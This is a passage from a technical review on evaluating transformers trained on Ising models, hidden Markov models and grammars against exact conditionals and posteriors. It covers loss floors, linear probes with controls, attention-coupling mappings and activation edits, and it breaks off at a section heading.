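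The experimenter can compute the divergence in each context directly from the exact probability and the network's probability, instead of estimating the gap by subtracting the floor from a noisy average loss. The values for individual contexts also show where the network is wrong, which matters because a small average divergence can hide a large error in a rare context. In the 4×4 example above, the rule that outputs 0.5 has a divergence of 0.085 nats in that one context.

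For next-spin prediction on a fully visible lattice, the losses of all the spins add up to $-\ln$ of the probability the network assigns to the whole configuration. The lowest possible average of this total is therefore the entropy of the Boltzmann distribution, $\ln Z - K\, d\ln Z/dK$. The planar methods give $\ln Z$ for large lattices, so this minimum can be computed even when enumeration is impossible.

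Białas, Korcyl and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Autoregressive Networks with probability priors*, used an exact $\ln Z$ to measure how far simple local rules fall short on a fully visible 32×32 lattice. Their first rule uses only the neighbours to the left and above, with log-odds $2K(s_{\text{left}} + s_{\text{above}})$. The neighbour to the right is still unknown, but the spin above that neighbour is known. Summing over the unknown one adds approximately $2\tanh^2\! K$ times the known one. Higher orders in $\tanh K$ bring in spins further along the row above and further back in the current row. The differences between their values and the exact ones, in nats for the whole lattice, are:

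| Rule | K = 0.40 | K = 0.4407 | K = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 190.7 | 242.9 | 341.3 |
| Known neighbours only | 26.0 | 41.9 | 80.9 |
| Up to second order | 13.8 | 24.5 | 53.8 |
| Up to fourth order | 8.1 | 14.3 | 33.2 |

At the critical coupling, the neighbour rule removes 83% of the gap without summing over any unknown spin, so a loss curve that has fallen most of the way is weak evidence that a network has learned to marginalise. These numbers differ slightly from the gap in the training loss because they average over lattices generated by the rule, whereas the training loss averages over the data. Part of the difference arises because the rules ignore the couplings that join the top row to the bottom one.

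Trained transformers have passed a similar check on fully visible lattices. In *IsingFormer*, Bunaiyan, Delacour and colleagues (2025) trained a next-spin transformer on 50×50 lattices at several temperatures, with the inverse temperature as an extra input. The free energy per spin of its samples matched the exact curve, including at temperatures missing from the training data. They also fixed half of the lattice, which they had never done in training, and let the transformer fill in the rest. After one sweep of ordinary simulation, in which every spin updates once, the variance of the energy was close to the exact value, while one sweep from a random start gave a poor estimate. Free energy and energy variance describe the whole lattice, so they do not show which individual conditionals are accurate, and the final sweep may have repaired some local errors.

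### Choosing the temperature

The coupling determines how much there is to learn from a hidden spin. The star shows this at both extremes. The table compares the lowest possible loss for $s_3$ with the loss of a predictor that uses only $s_1$, with the best possible confidence:

| Coupling K | Lowest possible loss | Loss using only $s_1$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6930 | 0.6931 | 0.00005 |
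| 0.5 | 0.6548 | 0.6702 | 0.0154 |
| 1.0 | 0.4551 | 0.5139 | 0.0588 |
| 2.0 | 0.1126 | 0.1528 | 0.0402 |

At $K = 0.1$, a constant answer of 0.5 is within 0.0001 nats of the optimum. Telling the one-neighbour rule from the exact one by their losses would take roughly 165,000 sampled predictions, so a modest training set contains almost no evidence for the exact rule. At $K = 1$, about 150 predictions are enough. At $K = 2$, the one-neighbour rule gives 93% of the possible improvement over 0.5, and its difference in loss from the exact rule starts to shrink again, so an intermediate coupling gives the clearest test.

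On a lattice, training is also slowest near the critical coupling. Teoh and Melko (2024), in *Autoregressive model path dependence near Ising criticality*, trained small transformers on fully visible lattices at couplings from 0.286 to 0.667. Early in training, the loss plateaued before falling further. The plateau was most pronounced near the transition and disappeared deep in either phase. An experimenter who trains for the same number of steps at every temperature might therefore undertrain the network most near the transition, where the hidden spins are most interesting, and mistake the resulting error for a property of the phase.

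### Lattice size, test data and spin order

Exact answers take little computation on a small lattice, but memorisation is easy. Teoh and Melko generated 100,000 samples at each setting and trained on 80% of them. Their 4×4 lattices have only 65,536 possible configurations, so near the critical coupling most of the held-out samples must also occur in the training set, and a random split can't reveal memorisation. At 16×16, their largest size, repeats are no longer a problem near the critical coupling.

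The 4×4 lattice with a hidden block has only 4,096 visible patterns, so to test generalisation on it, an experimenter would have to remove chosen patterns from the training data altogether. This changes the distribution the network learns from, so the experimenter would also have to recompute the exact conditionals and the loss floor without those patterns. If the training loss settles clearly below the floor, the network has memorised its data, because no predictor can settle below the floor on fresh samples.

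The training samples must come from the right distribution. If the simulation that generates them gets stuck, the network will learn the wrong conditional probabilities, even if it fits the samples well.

Next-spin prediction also requires choosing an order for the spins. Teoh and Melko compared two paths that follow the rows with two space-filling curves, which keep nearby sites closer together in the sequence. The transformers reached nearly the same final loss with all four paths but learned faster with the row-based ones. They learned fastest when every row was read from left to right, even though this order separates vertical neighbours by a full row. Early in training, networks with row-based paths reproduced correlations better in one lattice direction than in the other, so a probe applied at that stage could succeed or fail depending on the direction in which the evidence lay. Changing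 the order also changes which spins are still unknown at each step, so each order requires its own table of exact conditionals.

The network must be given each spin's position as well as its value, because the value is only "up" or "down". *Scalable Physics-Inspired Transformers for Spin Glasses* reports that adding a learned position vector to the vector for the spin's value is enough for the Ising model, although some spin glasses needed other schemes. Accuracy also depends on the type of network. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Lattice Thermodynamics* (2026) compared three types on fully visible 10×10 lattices after similar training times. A graph network deviated most from the reference values, while transformers, in which every site has access to every other, did better.

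### Masking several spins at once

A network that fills in several masked spins at once normally gives a separate probability for each. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer used this way can represent only distributions in which the filled-in spins are independent of one another given the visible ones. This restriction can raise the loss floor. For an isolated pair of masked neighbours with $K = 0.5$, the lowest possible loss is 1.386 nats when the network predicts the spins separately and 1.275 nats when it predicts them jointly. Judging an ordinary masked transformer against the joint value would make an optimal network look deficient.

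They also prove that masking larger sets of spins and predicting them jointly never increases the variance of the estimated parameters, provided that there are many samples and the fitted family contains the true distribution. In a test on synthetic data from a known Ising model, larger masked sets gave a smaller squared error in the estimated parameters for the same amount of data. But the model they fitted was itself an Ising model, which has a joint probability for every set of spins, so the experiment does not show that a transformer with separate outputs would learn better from more masking. Calculating the joint conditionals also takes more computation as the sets grow.

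Li and colleagues also consider a group of spins, all strongly coupled to one another, with a weak overall bias toward up. If the group starts mostly down, resampling it jointly turns it mostly up in one step with high probability. Updating every spin independently at the same time can leave a large enough group mostly down for any chosen number of steps, even though each update uses the exact conditional. If a masked network generates poor lattices, the cause may therefore be the sampling procedure rather than the network's conditionals. Comparing the conditionals directly avoids this ambiguity.

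### Reading couplings from attention weights

A low loss shows that the outputs are right, but it would be more informative to find the couplings in the weights. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, found a form of attention for which this is possible. The Potts model extends the Ising model to variables with more than two values, which physicists call colours. Rende and colleagues let different colours resemble one another to different degrees. If $s_j$ is a vector with a 1 in the place of its colour, $J_{ij}$ is the interaction between sites, $U$ is the matrix of similarities between colours and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, the probability that site $i$ has colour $\alpha$ given all the others is

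$$P(s_i = \alpha \mid \text{others}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{j} J_{ij}\, (U s_j)_\alpha\Big) .$$

In ordinary self-attention, each position takes a weighted average of "value" vectors from all positions, and both the weights and the values depend on a mixture of content and position. Rende and colleagues separated the two. In their factored attention, the weight $A_{ij}$ depends only on the positions $i$ and $j$, and the value $V s_j$ depends only on the colour. The network's prediction is then

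$$q(s_i = \alpha \mid \text{others}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{j} A_{ij}\, (V s_j)_\alpha\Big) ,$$

which has the same form as the exact conditional, with $A = \beta J$ and $V = U$. Training this layer by masked prediction is equivalent to the pseudo-likelihood method, a standard way to estimate couplings from data by fitting each variable's conditional given all the others. The estimates converge to the true couplings as the number of samples grows.

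Rende and colleagues compared factored and ordinary attention on fully visible sequences of 20 sites with 20 colours, using 3,000 samples and interactions $J_{ij}$ of either 0 or 1. One layer of factored attention reached the lowest possible loss, and its attention map matched $J$. One layer of ordinary attention did not reach that loss and recovered $J$ only in part. The loss rose steadily as they moved from fully separate to mixed treatment of position and colour. Three ordinary layers predicted better than one, but their attention could not be straightforwardly combined into a single map of couplings. In an ordinary transformer, therefore, the attention map can become harder to read as the predictions improve.

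For the Ising model, the value can be a single number $v$ times the spin, and the match becomes $vA_{ij} = K_{ij}$. Only the product is determined, because doubling $v$ and halving every weight leaves it unchanged. In the 2023 design, the attention weights are positive and add up to one for each site. For an interior spin on a square lattice, each neighbour can have a weight of 0.25, with $v = 4K$. A corner spin has only two neighbours, so the other half of the weight must go to a position that contributes nothing, such as the masked position itself, whose value is zero. Because the weights are positive, a single layer with one shared $v$ cannot represent couplings of both signs. The experiment did not test that case, because every interaction was 0 or 1.

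Factored attention trained on the three visible spins of the star would recover the effective coupling between each pair. These weights would describe the visible distribution correctly but give the wrong graph. With four visible spins around the hidden one, the exact log-odds of each visible spin also contain a product of the other three, which a single layer of factored attention cannot produce.

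More layers can supply such products. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024), Rende, Gerace and colleagues stacked factored layers with a squaring operation between them and showed that $n$ layers can express interactions among up to $2^{n-1}+1$ variables. By this count, the four-spin star needs three layers. They trained such networks on 25,600 fully visible sequences with four-body interactions. One layer reached the loss of the best two-body model, two layers that of the best three-body model, and three layers the lowest possible loss.

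The three-layer network's loss levelled off first at the two-body value and then at the three-body value before it reached the floor. Without reference values, either plateau could have looked like the end of training. Rende and colleagues obtained these references by training models with the correct mathematical form, so the values are close estimates rather than exact calculations. In the four-spin star, the corresponding plateau would be easy to miss because the best pairwise model is almost as good as the true one.

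### Training loss and attention across 29 temperatures

Özönder proposed using a transformer's ability to learn from spin configurations, or "learnability", to locate a phase transition. The study used fully visible 80×80 lattices at 29 temperatures between 1.6 and 20, with 100 configurations at each. At every temperature, Özönder trained a new one-layer transformer with four attention heads for five passes through the data, with 6% of the spins masked. The final training loss rose sharply between temperatures 2.2 and 2.3, which bracket the exact critical temperature of 2.27.

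This is good evidence that the loss can locate the transition, but it does not show what the networks learned. Özönder reports neither a held-out loss nor the lowest possible loss. For an infinite lattice with all neighbours visible, the lowest possible loss is about 0.25 nats at the critical temperature and 0.688 at temperature 20. Always answering 0.5 gives 0.693, so there is hardly anything to learn at temperature 20, and the high loss there is not a failure of learning. There is much more to learn just above the transition, yet Özönder describes the losses at temperatures above 2.2 as uniformly high. If they are really about equal, the networks near the transition had not learned even the four-neighbour rule. That would not be surprising, because five passes through 100 configurations allow at most 500 weight updates.

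A network that only counts the visible spins and predicts the majority direction, with the right confidence, would also show the sharp rise in training loss. On an infinite lattice, its loss would be 0.34 at temperature 2.2 and 0.693 everywhere above the critical temperature, where there is no majority. The rise is therefore not evidence that a network has learned how neighbours interact. Comparing the network's outputs with the exact conditional probabilities could provide that evidence, especially for spins whose neighbours point against the majority.

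Özönder's second measure is the entropy of the attention weights, calculated by treating all the entries of a 6,400×6,400 attention matrix as one probability distribution. The entropy is low when a few pairs of positions hold most of the weight. It was lower in the ordered phase and rose markedly across the transition, although the attention maps changed abruptly slightly below the transition temperature, between 2.1 and 2.2. Özönder interprets the weights as learned correlations between spins. But shuffling the entries of the matrix doesn't change the entropy, so it cannot show whether the attention falls on neighbouring spins or arbitrary ones. Checking this would require comparing the attention map with the lattice's neighbour pairs, as Rende and colleagues did with $J$.

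## Testing probes against the exact posterior

A probe for a hidden spin can succeed because the network has computed the posterior, or because the visible spins make the hidden spin easy to infer. With the exact posterior, an experimenter can calculate the highest score any probe could reach and how much of that score is available without a network.

### The highest possible score

In the star with one hidden spin $h$, three visible spins and $K = 0.5$, the best guess for $h$ is the direction in which most of the visible spins point. All three agree in 41.0% of samples, and the guess is then right with probability 0.953. In the other 59.0% it is right with probability 0.731. The overall accuracy is

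$$0.410 \times 0.953 + 0.590 \times 0.731 = 0.822 .$$

The network's activations depend only on the visible spins, so no probe of those activations can predict the hidden spin in fresh samples more accurately than the exact posterior, whose accuracy is 82.2%. A reliably higher score means that information has leaked, for example because the experimenter left the hidden spin in the input or scored the probe on the samples used to fit it. A slightly higher score can also occur by chance. With 1,000 test samples the standard error is 1.2 percentage points, so a score of 83.5% is unremarkable, but with 10,000 samples it is more than three standard errors above the limit.

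X reports such ceilings for transformers trained on three versions of a four-state hidden Markov model, in which the symbols gave strong, medium or weak evidence about the state. Linear probes identified the sampled state correctly 55.1%, 51.2% and 37.0% of the time. These accuracies would look poor against 100%, but they are close to the 55.7%, 51.7% and 38.0% that an ideal observer would have scored.

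Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a probe's confidence is right. A probe that always gives the majority direction in the star a probability of 0.6 still scores 82.2%, although the correct probability is 0.953 or 0.731. Experimenters should therefore score probes against the posterior. A perfect probe has an $R^2$ of 1 against the posterior but only 0.46 against sampled values of $h$, because the rest of their variance is chance. Fitting the probe to sampled values with a cross-entropy loss is fine, because the posterior minimises that loss too, but the fit needs more data because the samples are noisy.

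The posterior must also be computed from exactly the spins that the network has received. In the star, the posterior for $h$ changes as each visible spin arrives, so even a perfect probe would seem inaccurate if it were scored against the wrong step. X avoids this error by using the belief before the current symbol arrives, since the network predicts that symbol from the earlier ones alone.

### When a linear probe works on the raw spins

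A more serious problem with the star is that the log-odds that $h$ points up, $2K(s_1+s_2+s_3)$, are a linear function of the inputs. A linear probe applied directly to the three visible spins therefore recovers the log-odds perfectly, without a network. The same is true of any hidden spin whose neighbours are all visible. If a probe of the network's activations succeeds on such a spin, it shows only that the activations still contain the inputs.

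Using the probability as the target instead of the log-odds doesn't help. The best linear fit from the raw spins to the probability already has an $R^2$ of 0.972, so an apparent improvement to 1 might come only from the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities.

Adjacent hidden spins break the linear rule, although only slightly. In the 4×4 lattice with the hidden inner block, suppose that the visible neighbours of $h_1$ cancel, as do those of the diagonally opposite spin $h_3$. The evidence about $h_1$ then comes through its hidden neighbours, $h_2$ and $h_4$. Summing over $h_3$ leaves a factor proportional to $C = \cosh 2K$ if $h_2$ and $h_4$ agree and to 1 if they differ. What remains is a sum over the four combinations of $h_2$ and $h_4$. If both visible neighbours of $h_2$ point up and those of $h_4$ cancel, the odds that $h_1$ points up are

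$$\frac{e^{4K}C + e^{2K} + e^{-2K} + e^{-4K}C}{C + e^{2K} + e^{-2K} + C} = \cosh^2 2K = 2.381 ,$$

and the log-odds are 0.868. If the visible neighbours of $h_4$ point up as well, the odds are

$$\frac{e^{6K}C + 2 + e^{-6K}C}{e^{2K}C + 2 + e^{-2K}C} = \frac{33.07}{6.76} = 4.890 ,$$

and the log-odds are 1.587. A linear rule would have doubled the first figure to 1.735. The exact value is lower because $h_3$ connects $h_2$ to $h_4$, so evidence at one of them has already influenced the other. Without $h_3$, the two contributions would add exactly.

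The shortfall of 0.148 in the log-odds lowers the probability from 0.850 to 0.830, a difference that an ordinary probe score will not detect. Averaged over samples from this lattice, a linear formula using only the visible spins explains 99.8% of the variance in the exact log-odds of $h_1$, so almost any network that keeps a copy of its input would appear to represent the posterior. The experimenter has to test the remaining 0.2%, either by scoring the probe on patterns where the linear rule fails or by measuring the shortfall directly. A stronger coupling also helps because it makes the shortfall larger. At $K = 1$, the log-odds are 2.650 with evidence at one hidden neighbour and 3.915 with evidence at both, which is 1.385 less than double the first value.

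### Controls

The arithmetic above suggests fitting the same kind of probe to the raw visible spins as a first control. If this probe does as well as the one on the activations, there is no evidence that the network computed anything. Both probes should use the same target, amount of data and test samples.

The experimenter should fit the probe to an untrained network with the same architecture as well as to the raw spins. A network with random weights already computes many nonlinear combinations of its inputs, and a linear probe can sometimes combine these into a nonlinear function such as the one for the hidden block. A probe on the trained network could therefore outperform one on the raw spins even if training contributed nothing. Any advantage of the trained network over the untrained one is due to training.

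A third control shuffles the targets, so that each visible pattern is paired with the posterior of another. If the probe still fits well, it has enough free weights to memorise its data. This control cannot detect the linear shortcut, because a probe on the raw spins of the star fits the real targets but not the shuffled ones.

The remaining problem is that the probe may be reading the network's prediction. In the star, the log-odds of $h$ are a fixed multiple of those of the next spin at each step (about 2.3 after one spin has arrived and 2.72 after two), so a probe fitted at a single step cannot show which of the two it has read. On the 4×4 lattice it is possible to find visible patterns with equal predictions and different posteriors. Take $K = 0.5$ again and mask the second spin of the top row, which lies above $h_1$. Let the top-left corner point down, and let the third spin of the top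 row and the visible spin to the left of $h_1$ point up. Now compare two ways of completing the pattern:

| Visible neighbours of $h_2$ | Of $h_3$ | Of $h_4$ | Exact prediction for the masked spin | Exact posterior for $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both up | One up, one down | Both down | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| One up, one down | One up, one down | One up, one down | 0.607 | 0.624 |

In the first pattern, the evidence at $h_2$ and $h_4$ cancels at $h_1$, so the masked spin has the same probability as it would without that evidence. A probe that only rescales the prediction must therefore give $h_2$ the same probability in both patterns. A probe that gives 0.863 and 0.624 uses other information. That information could still be the raw spins, which differ between the two patterns, so this control cannot replace the others.

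A network can fail this test and still predict well, because filling in this spin doesn't require $h_2$'s posterior. The network may compute that posterior only when another masked spin requires it.

### Belief states in hidden Markov models

Most of the evidence about probes for posteriors comes from hidden Markov models. X applied two of these controls to the three versions described above. The probes were linear, and the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior, so lower is better:

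| Evidence in the symbols | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols, no network | $R^2$, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 | 0.925 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 | 0.849 |
| Weak | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 | 0.777 |

The control columns show that the trained network has no reliable advantage over the untrained one, and that a probe given only the last four symbols does as well or better. The $R^2$ values are therefore not good evidence of learned beliefs. X concludes that the posterior was accessible but that the probe did not show that training had created it.

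The networks in the weak-evidence version may have learned very little. X stopped training once the validation loss was within 0.02 nats of the lowest possible loss, and the average gap in this version was 0.019. The emission probabilities listed in X imply that even an observer who knew the hidden state would predict only about 0.019 nats better than one who used fixed symbol frequencies, so a network could have met the stopping rule without using its context. This objection is much weaker for the strong-evidence version, where the symbols reveal far more about the state.

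The best-known positive result is in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, an essay and later a paper by Shai, Marzen and colleagues. They trained a four-layer transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. An observer's belief about the state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves this point according to Bayes' rule:

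$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}} ,$$

where $\eta$ is the old belief written as a row vector, $T^{(x)}$ contains the joint probabilities of emitting symbol $x$ and moving to each state, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Repeating these moves for all possible sequences produces a fractal pattern of points.

Shai and colleagues recorded the 64-dimensional residual stream, the vector that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to, and fitted a linear regression from it to the exact beliefs. The fitted points reproduced the fractal. The pattern was missing at the start of training and emerged gradually. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle.

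These controls make overfitting an unlikely explanation, but they don't separate beliefs from predictions. In Mess3, the next-symbol probabilities are an invertible linear function of the belief. With the parameters in this experiment, each predicted probability is 0.659 times as far from one third as the corresponding belief. This is the same difficulty as in the star. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* states that no linear probe can distinguish beliefs from predictions in Mess3.

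Shai and colleagues' second process, Random–Random–XOR, is better suited to the purpose. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle starts can be in 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next bit. The researchers compared the distances between belief states in the network's representation with the exact distances between the beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) and between the next-bit predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

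This is evidence that the network keeps information beyond its next prediction. However, the comparison is biased towards beliefs, because the researchers fitted the representation to them. No single layer contained the full geometry, so the regression used the activations of all layers together, and that gave it many more weights. The shuffled and held-out tests described above were for Mess3, so probes on the raw bits and on an untrained network would be especially useful for this second process.

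*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) uses a hidden chain with three states and two symbols, designed so that different beliefs about the state can give the same next prediction. The first two states usually emit their own symbol, and the third emits either with probability one half. An observer who is undecided between the first two states therefore makes the same prediction as one who is certain of the third. After the next symbol their beliefs differ, because the first observer now strongly favours one state and the second has learned nothing. A linear probe recovered the belief, including the part that has no effect on the next prediction, better from the trained network than from an untrained network or from the last eight symbols. X's negative result is therefore not general. Whether a trained network beats these baselines depends on the process and on how well the network has learned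 it.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* tested existing language models on 40 processes. For each process, the researchers calculated how far a linear probe's accuracy in recovering beliefs should exceed the level set by the controls if the model tracked beliefs. The measured surplus followed the calculated surplus across the processes. For Mess3, both were zero, which shows that the probe does not always find a surplus. These results are good evidence that the models represent more than their next predictions.

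The exact posterior is only one of several quantities a network might track. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) fits probes to the running state estimates of several candidate algorithms, including ones based on short runs of recent symbols, and compares how well each explains the activations. This comparison is more informative than testing only a probe for the exact posterior, because a cruder algorithm's estimates may correlate strongly with that posterior.

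### Should the result have been expected?

One objection is that a good predictor had to contain the beliefs anyway. The future of a hidden Markov model depends on the past only through the posterior over its current state, so a network that discarded information about that posterior would eventually make a worse prediction. On this view, the probe only confirms that the network predicts well, which its loss had already shown.

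The argument is strongest for a recurrent network, because its internal state is all it retains from earlier symbols. A transformer can attend to every earlier position, so it could in principle recompute what it needs for each prediction. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious for transformers, and they treat it as a hypothesis to test.

More importantly, the argument doesn't cover the form in which the information appears. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein constructed by hand. It predicts Random–Random–XOR perfectly but doesn't represent the beliefs linearly. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work, and the linear form was an experimental discovery. The objection is correct that finding the information somewhere in a good predictor is unremarkable. It is also largely correct for Mess3, where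 the beliefs are so close to the outputs.

Neither side of this argument has established how the network obtains the beliefs. Shai and colleagues say that they did not directly test whether their networks carry out Bayesian updating, and Emneby and colleagues note that the original study did not intervene on the recovered directions to test their causal role.

### Ancestors in a tree

Garnier-Brun and colleagues studied a tree in which the hidden variables are the ancestors of the visible symbols, as they would be in an Ising model with hidden spins at the branching points. Each symbol can take four values and produces two children, so there are 16 visible symbols after four generations. The researchers trained four-layer transformers to fill in a masked visible symbol.

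They could also remove part of the tree's structure, which they call hierarchical filtering. In a filtered tree, the symbols at a chosen level are independent of one another given the root, so strong correlations exist only within smaller blocks of tips. The researchers trained networks on data with one level of filtering and tested them on data with another. Belief propagation that still assumes the training level makes predictable errors on the test data, and the networks matched its accuracy. This match is stronger evidence than a low loss that the networks learned the same rule, because a network using some other accurate rule would be unlikely to make errors at the same rate.

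Next they froze a network trained on unfiltered data and probed it for the ancestors of individual tips, using each ancestor's actual value as the target. This is equivalent to using the posterior here, because the rules of the unfiltered tree allow each pair of children only one possible parent. The complete set of tips therefore determines every ancestor with certainty, and the highest possible accuracy is 100%.

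The researchers fitted a separate probe, a small two-layer network, for each combination of layer and ancestor, using 16,384 labelled examples. After one layer of the transformer, probes could accurately recover the parent of a tip. After two layers, they could also recover the grandparent, and so on. Accuracy fell for ancestors more generations back than the number of layers.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues reject the explanation that the two-layer probes worked out the ancestors by themselves, because the probes had the same training data at every layer but their accuracy differed greatly between layers. Each probe also received activations from only one position. A single tip doesn't determine its higher ancestors, so the transformer must have brought in information about other tips. But attention may only have collected the tips that determine an ancestor, leaving the probe to compute the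 ancestor from them. Probes on all the relevant raw tips, and on an untrained transformer, would measure how much the probe's own computation contributes.

### Phrases in a grammar

Exact posteriors can also be computed for sentences from a probabilistic context-free grammar. Such a grammar starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols with pairs of symbols or with words, each with a fixed probability. The hidden variable is the tree of replacements. For any stretch of words, the inside probability is the probability that a given symbol produces those words, and the outside probability is the probability of generating the rest of the sentence with that symbol in place of the stretch. Their product, divided by the probability of the whole sentence, is the posterior probability that the stretch is a phrase produced by that symbol.

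Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, trained masked language models on artificial sentences from a grammar fitted to English, so a probe could not rely on the clues that meaning can provide in real text. They also proved that the inside–outside algorithm, which computes the probability that a given span of words forms a phrase, achieves the lowest possible loss on the masked-word task.

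Their probe received the activations at the first and last word of a stretch and estimated how likely it was to be a phrase. They tried a linear probe and a two-layer network with 16 hidden neurons. The table gives the correlation with the exact values for models with 12 attention heads, tested on sentences from a corpus of real English:

| Words in the stretch | 12-layer model, linear probe | 12-layer model, two-layer probe | 1-layer model, linear probe | 1-layer model, two-layer probe |
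|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The correlations were much lower when the probe received the initial word embeddings. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that training encourages the model to approximate the inside–outside algorithm.

The one-layer model's results support a weaker conclusion. Zhao and colleagues' construction of the exact algorithm needs $2L-1$ layers for a sentence of $L$ words, or 49 layers for a typical sentence of 25. A single layer cannot carry out that computation, yet the probe still reached a correlation of 0.68 for stretches of ten words. Much of the score must come from simpler cues that correlate with the exact probabilities. The baseline is also less demanding than it appears, because the initial embeddings at two positions describe only two words, while the later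 activations may include information about all the others. A probe on the initial embeddings of every word would be a fairer comparison.

The researchers also used Hewitt and Liang's control task to measure how much their probes could memorise. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes to predict it. A related linear probe, which predicts changes in the depth of the parse tree, was right 60.6% of the time on the initial embeddings and 80.3% on its best layers. The two-layer version reached 81.5%, about one point higher, but it was also considerably better at learning random labels. On the initial embeddings, it learned 86.1% of them, compared with 75.8% for the linear probe.

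### Bayesian wind tunnels

Another group of studies compares the network's outputs with the exact answer and relies less on probes. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) call a task a "Bayesian wind tunnel" if it has a known posterior and too many possible cases to memorise. In one of their tasks, every sequence comes from a newly generated hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. Each sequence has a header that encodes the model's probabilities, which the network has to use to interpret the symbols that follow.

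The main measure is the difference between the entropy of the network's output and that of the exact distribution. On sequences of the length used in training, a transformer with 2.68 million parameters had an average error of 0.000075 bits. The error rose to 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long. A plain feed-forward network of the same size, given the entire context, had an error of about 0.4 bits at both lengths. It serves as a kind of raw-input control, showing that having all the information was not enough for it to learn the answer under the same training.

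Entropy alone is a risky measure for hidden spins. A spin has the same entropy whether its probability of being up is 0.881 or 0.119, so a network that swapped up and down for every spin would pass a test based only on entropy. Agarwal and colleagues recognise that different distributions can have the same entropy, and they also report a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 nats from the exact distribution. But they give the average total variation distance as 0.018. With a divergence that small, the distance can be at most 0.015, even under the looser of its two usual definitions, so at least one of these figures needs correction.

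The description of the training target is also inconsistent, giving the posterior over the hidden state in one place and the next observation in another. If the researchers trained the network to output the posterior, they supervised it directly and gave it an easier task than inferring a hidden variable from visible data.

The internal probes in this study test only the entropy of the posterior, not the probabilities of individual states. They don't show where the network represents its belief, or whether it does so linearly. In Mamba, a recurrent-style network, the entropy error was only 0.024 bits, but a linear probe on the final layer explained just 40% of the variance in the exact entropy. A network can evidently predict well even when a linear probe recovers the exact entropy poorly.

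Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, obtained a network's posterior without a probe. The hidden variable in their first task is the type of a function on 16 symbols. With equal probability, the function is either a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around at 16, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. After three examples consistent with a rotation, the exact posterior for the rotation type is 0.995. If the network's posterior for a rotation is $P$ after $k$ such examples, it should assign probability $P + (1-P)/(16-k)$ to the output of the rotation that fits the examples. The researchers set this expression equal to the probability the network assigned to that output and solved for $P$.

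With ordinary numbers as symbols, the network learned the task fairly well, with an entropy error of 0.12 bits. When the researchers gave the symbols new meanings in every sequence and explained them in a header, the entropy error was 1.28 bits and the average error in $P$ was 0.92. That is close to the score of a network that always treats the function as arbitrary. The header contained everything needed for the correct answer, but the network failed to compute the posterior from it. On another task, where the network had to distinguish functions that return every input to itself when applied twice from those that do so when applied three times, the error in $P$ was below 0.001.

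The same method works for the star. The probability that $s_3$ points up is $0.269 + 0.462P$, where $P$ is the posterior probability that $h$ points up. A network that outputs 0.676 therefore behaves as if $P$ were 0.881, and an experimenter can calculate this value without probing the activations. On the 4×4 lattice, the output does not determine the posterior of every hidden spin. The two patterns in the earlier table both give a prediction of 0.607, although the posterior for $h_2$ is 0.863 in one and 0.624 in the other. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to combine predictions for several masked spins or probe the activations.

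## Testing interventions against exact conditionals

A probe can pass every control and still read information that the network does not use. To test whether the network uses it, an experimenter edits the activations and checks whether the predictions change by the right amount. The experimenter can compute that amount exactly for a small Ising model, but first has to decide what the edit represents.

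### Three references for an edit

Suppose again that $s_1$ and $s_2$ both point up in the star with $K = 0.5$. The posterior probability that the hidden spin $h$ points up is 0.881, and a Bayes-optimal network predicts that $s_3$ points up with probability 0.676. If an edit is meant to flip $h$ to down, there are three ways to define the correct new prediction.

Conditioning treats the value of $h$ as one more observation. Given that $h$ points down, $s_3$ points up with probability 0.269, whatever the values of $s_1$ and $s_2$.

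Belief replacement changes the probability of $h$ without making it certain. If the new probability that $h$ points up is $b$, the prediction for $s_3$ should be $0.269 + 0.462\,b$, the same formula that recovers a belief from the network's output.

Replacing a belief $b$ of 0.881 with 0.119 should move the prediction from 0.676 to 0.324. Conditioning is the special case in which $b$ is 0 or 1.

A causal intervention acts on the process that generates the data, for example by holding $h$ in the down state with a strong local magnet while the other spins settle. The effect on $s_3$ then depends on how the spins influence one another, which their joint probabilities do not always determine.

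Belief replacement is usually the right reference for an edit. The network never receives $h$, so an exact belief about $h$ is never certain, and activations copied from another input encode a belief such as 0.119 or 0.5. Scoring such an edit against 0.269 would make a perfect edit look incomplete.

### Clamping a spin and observing it

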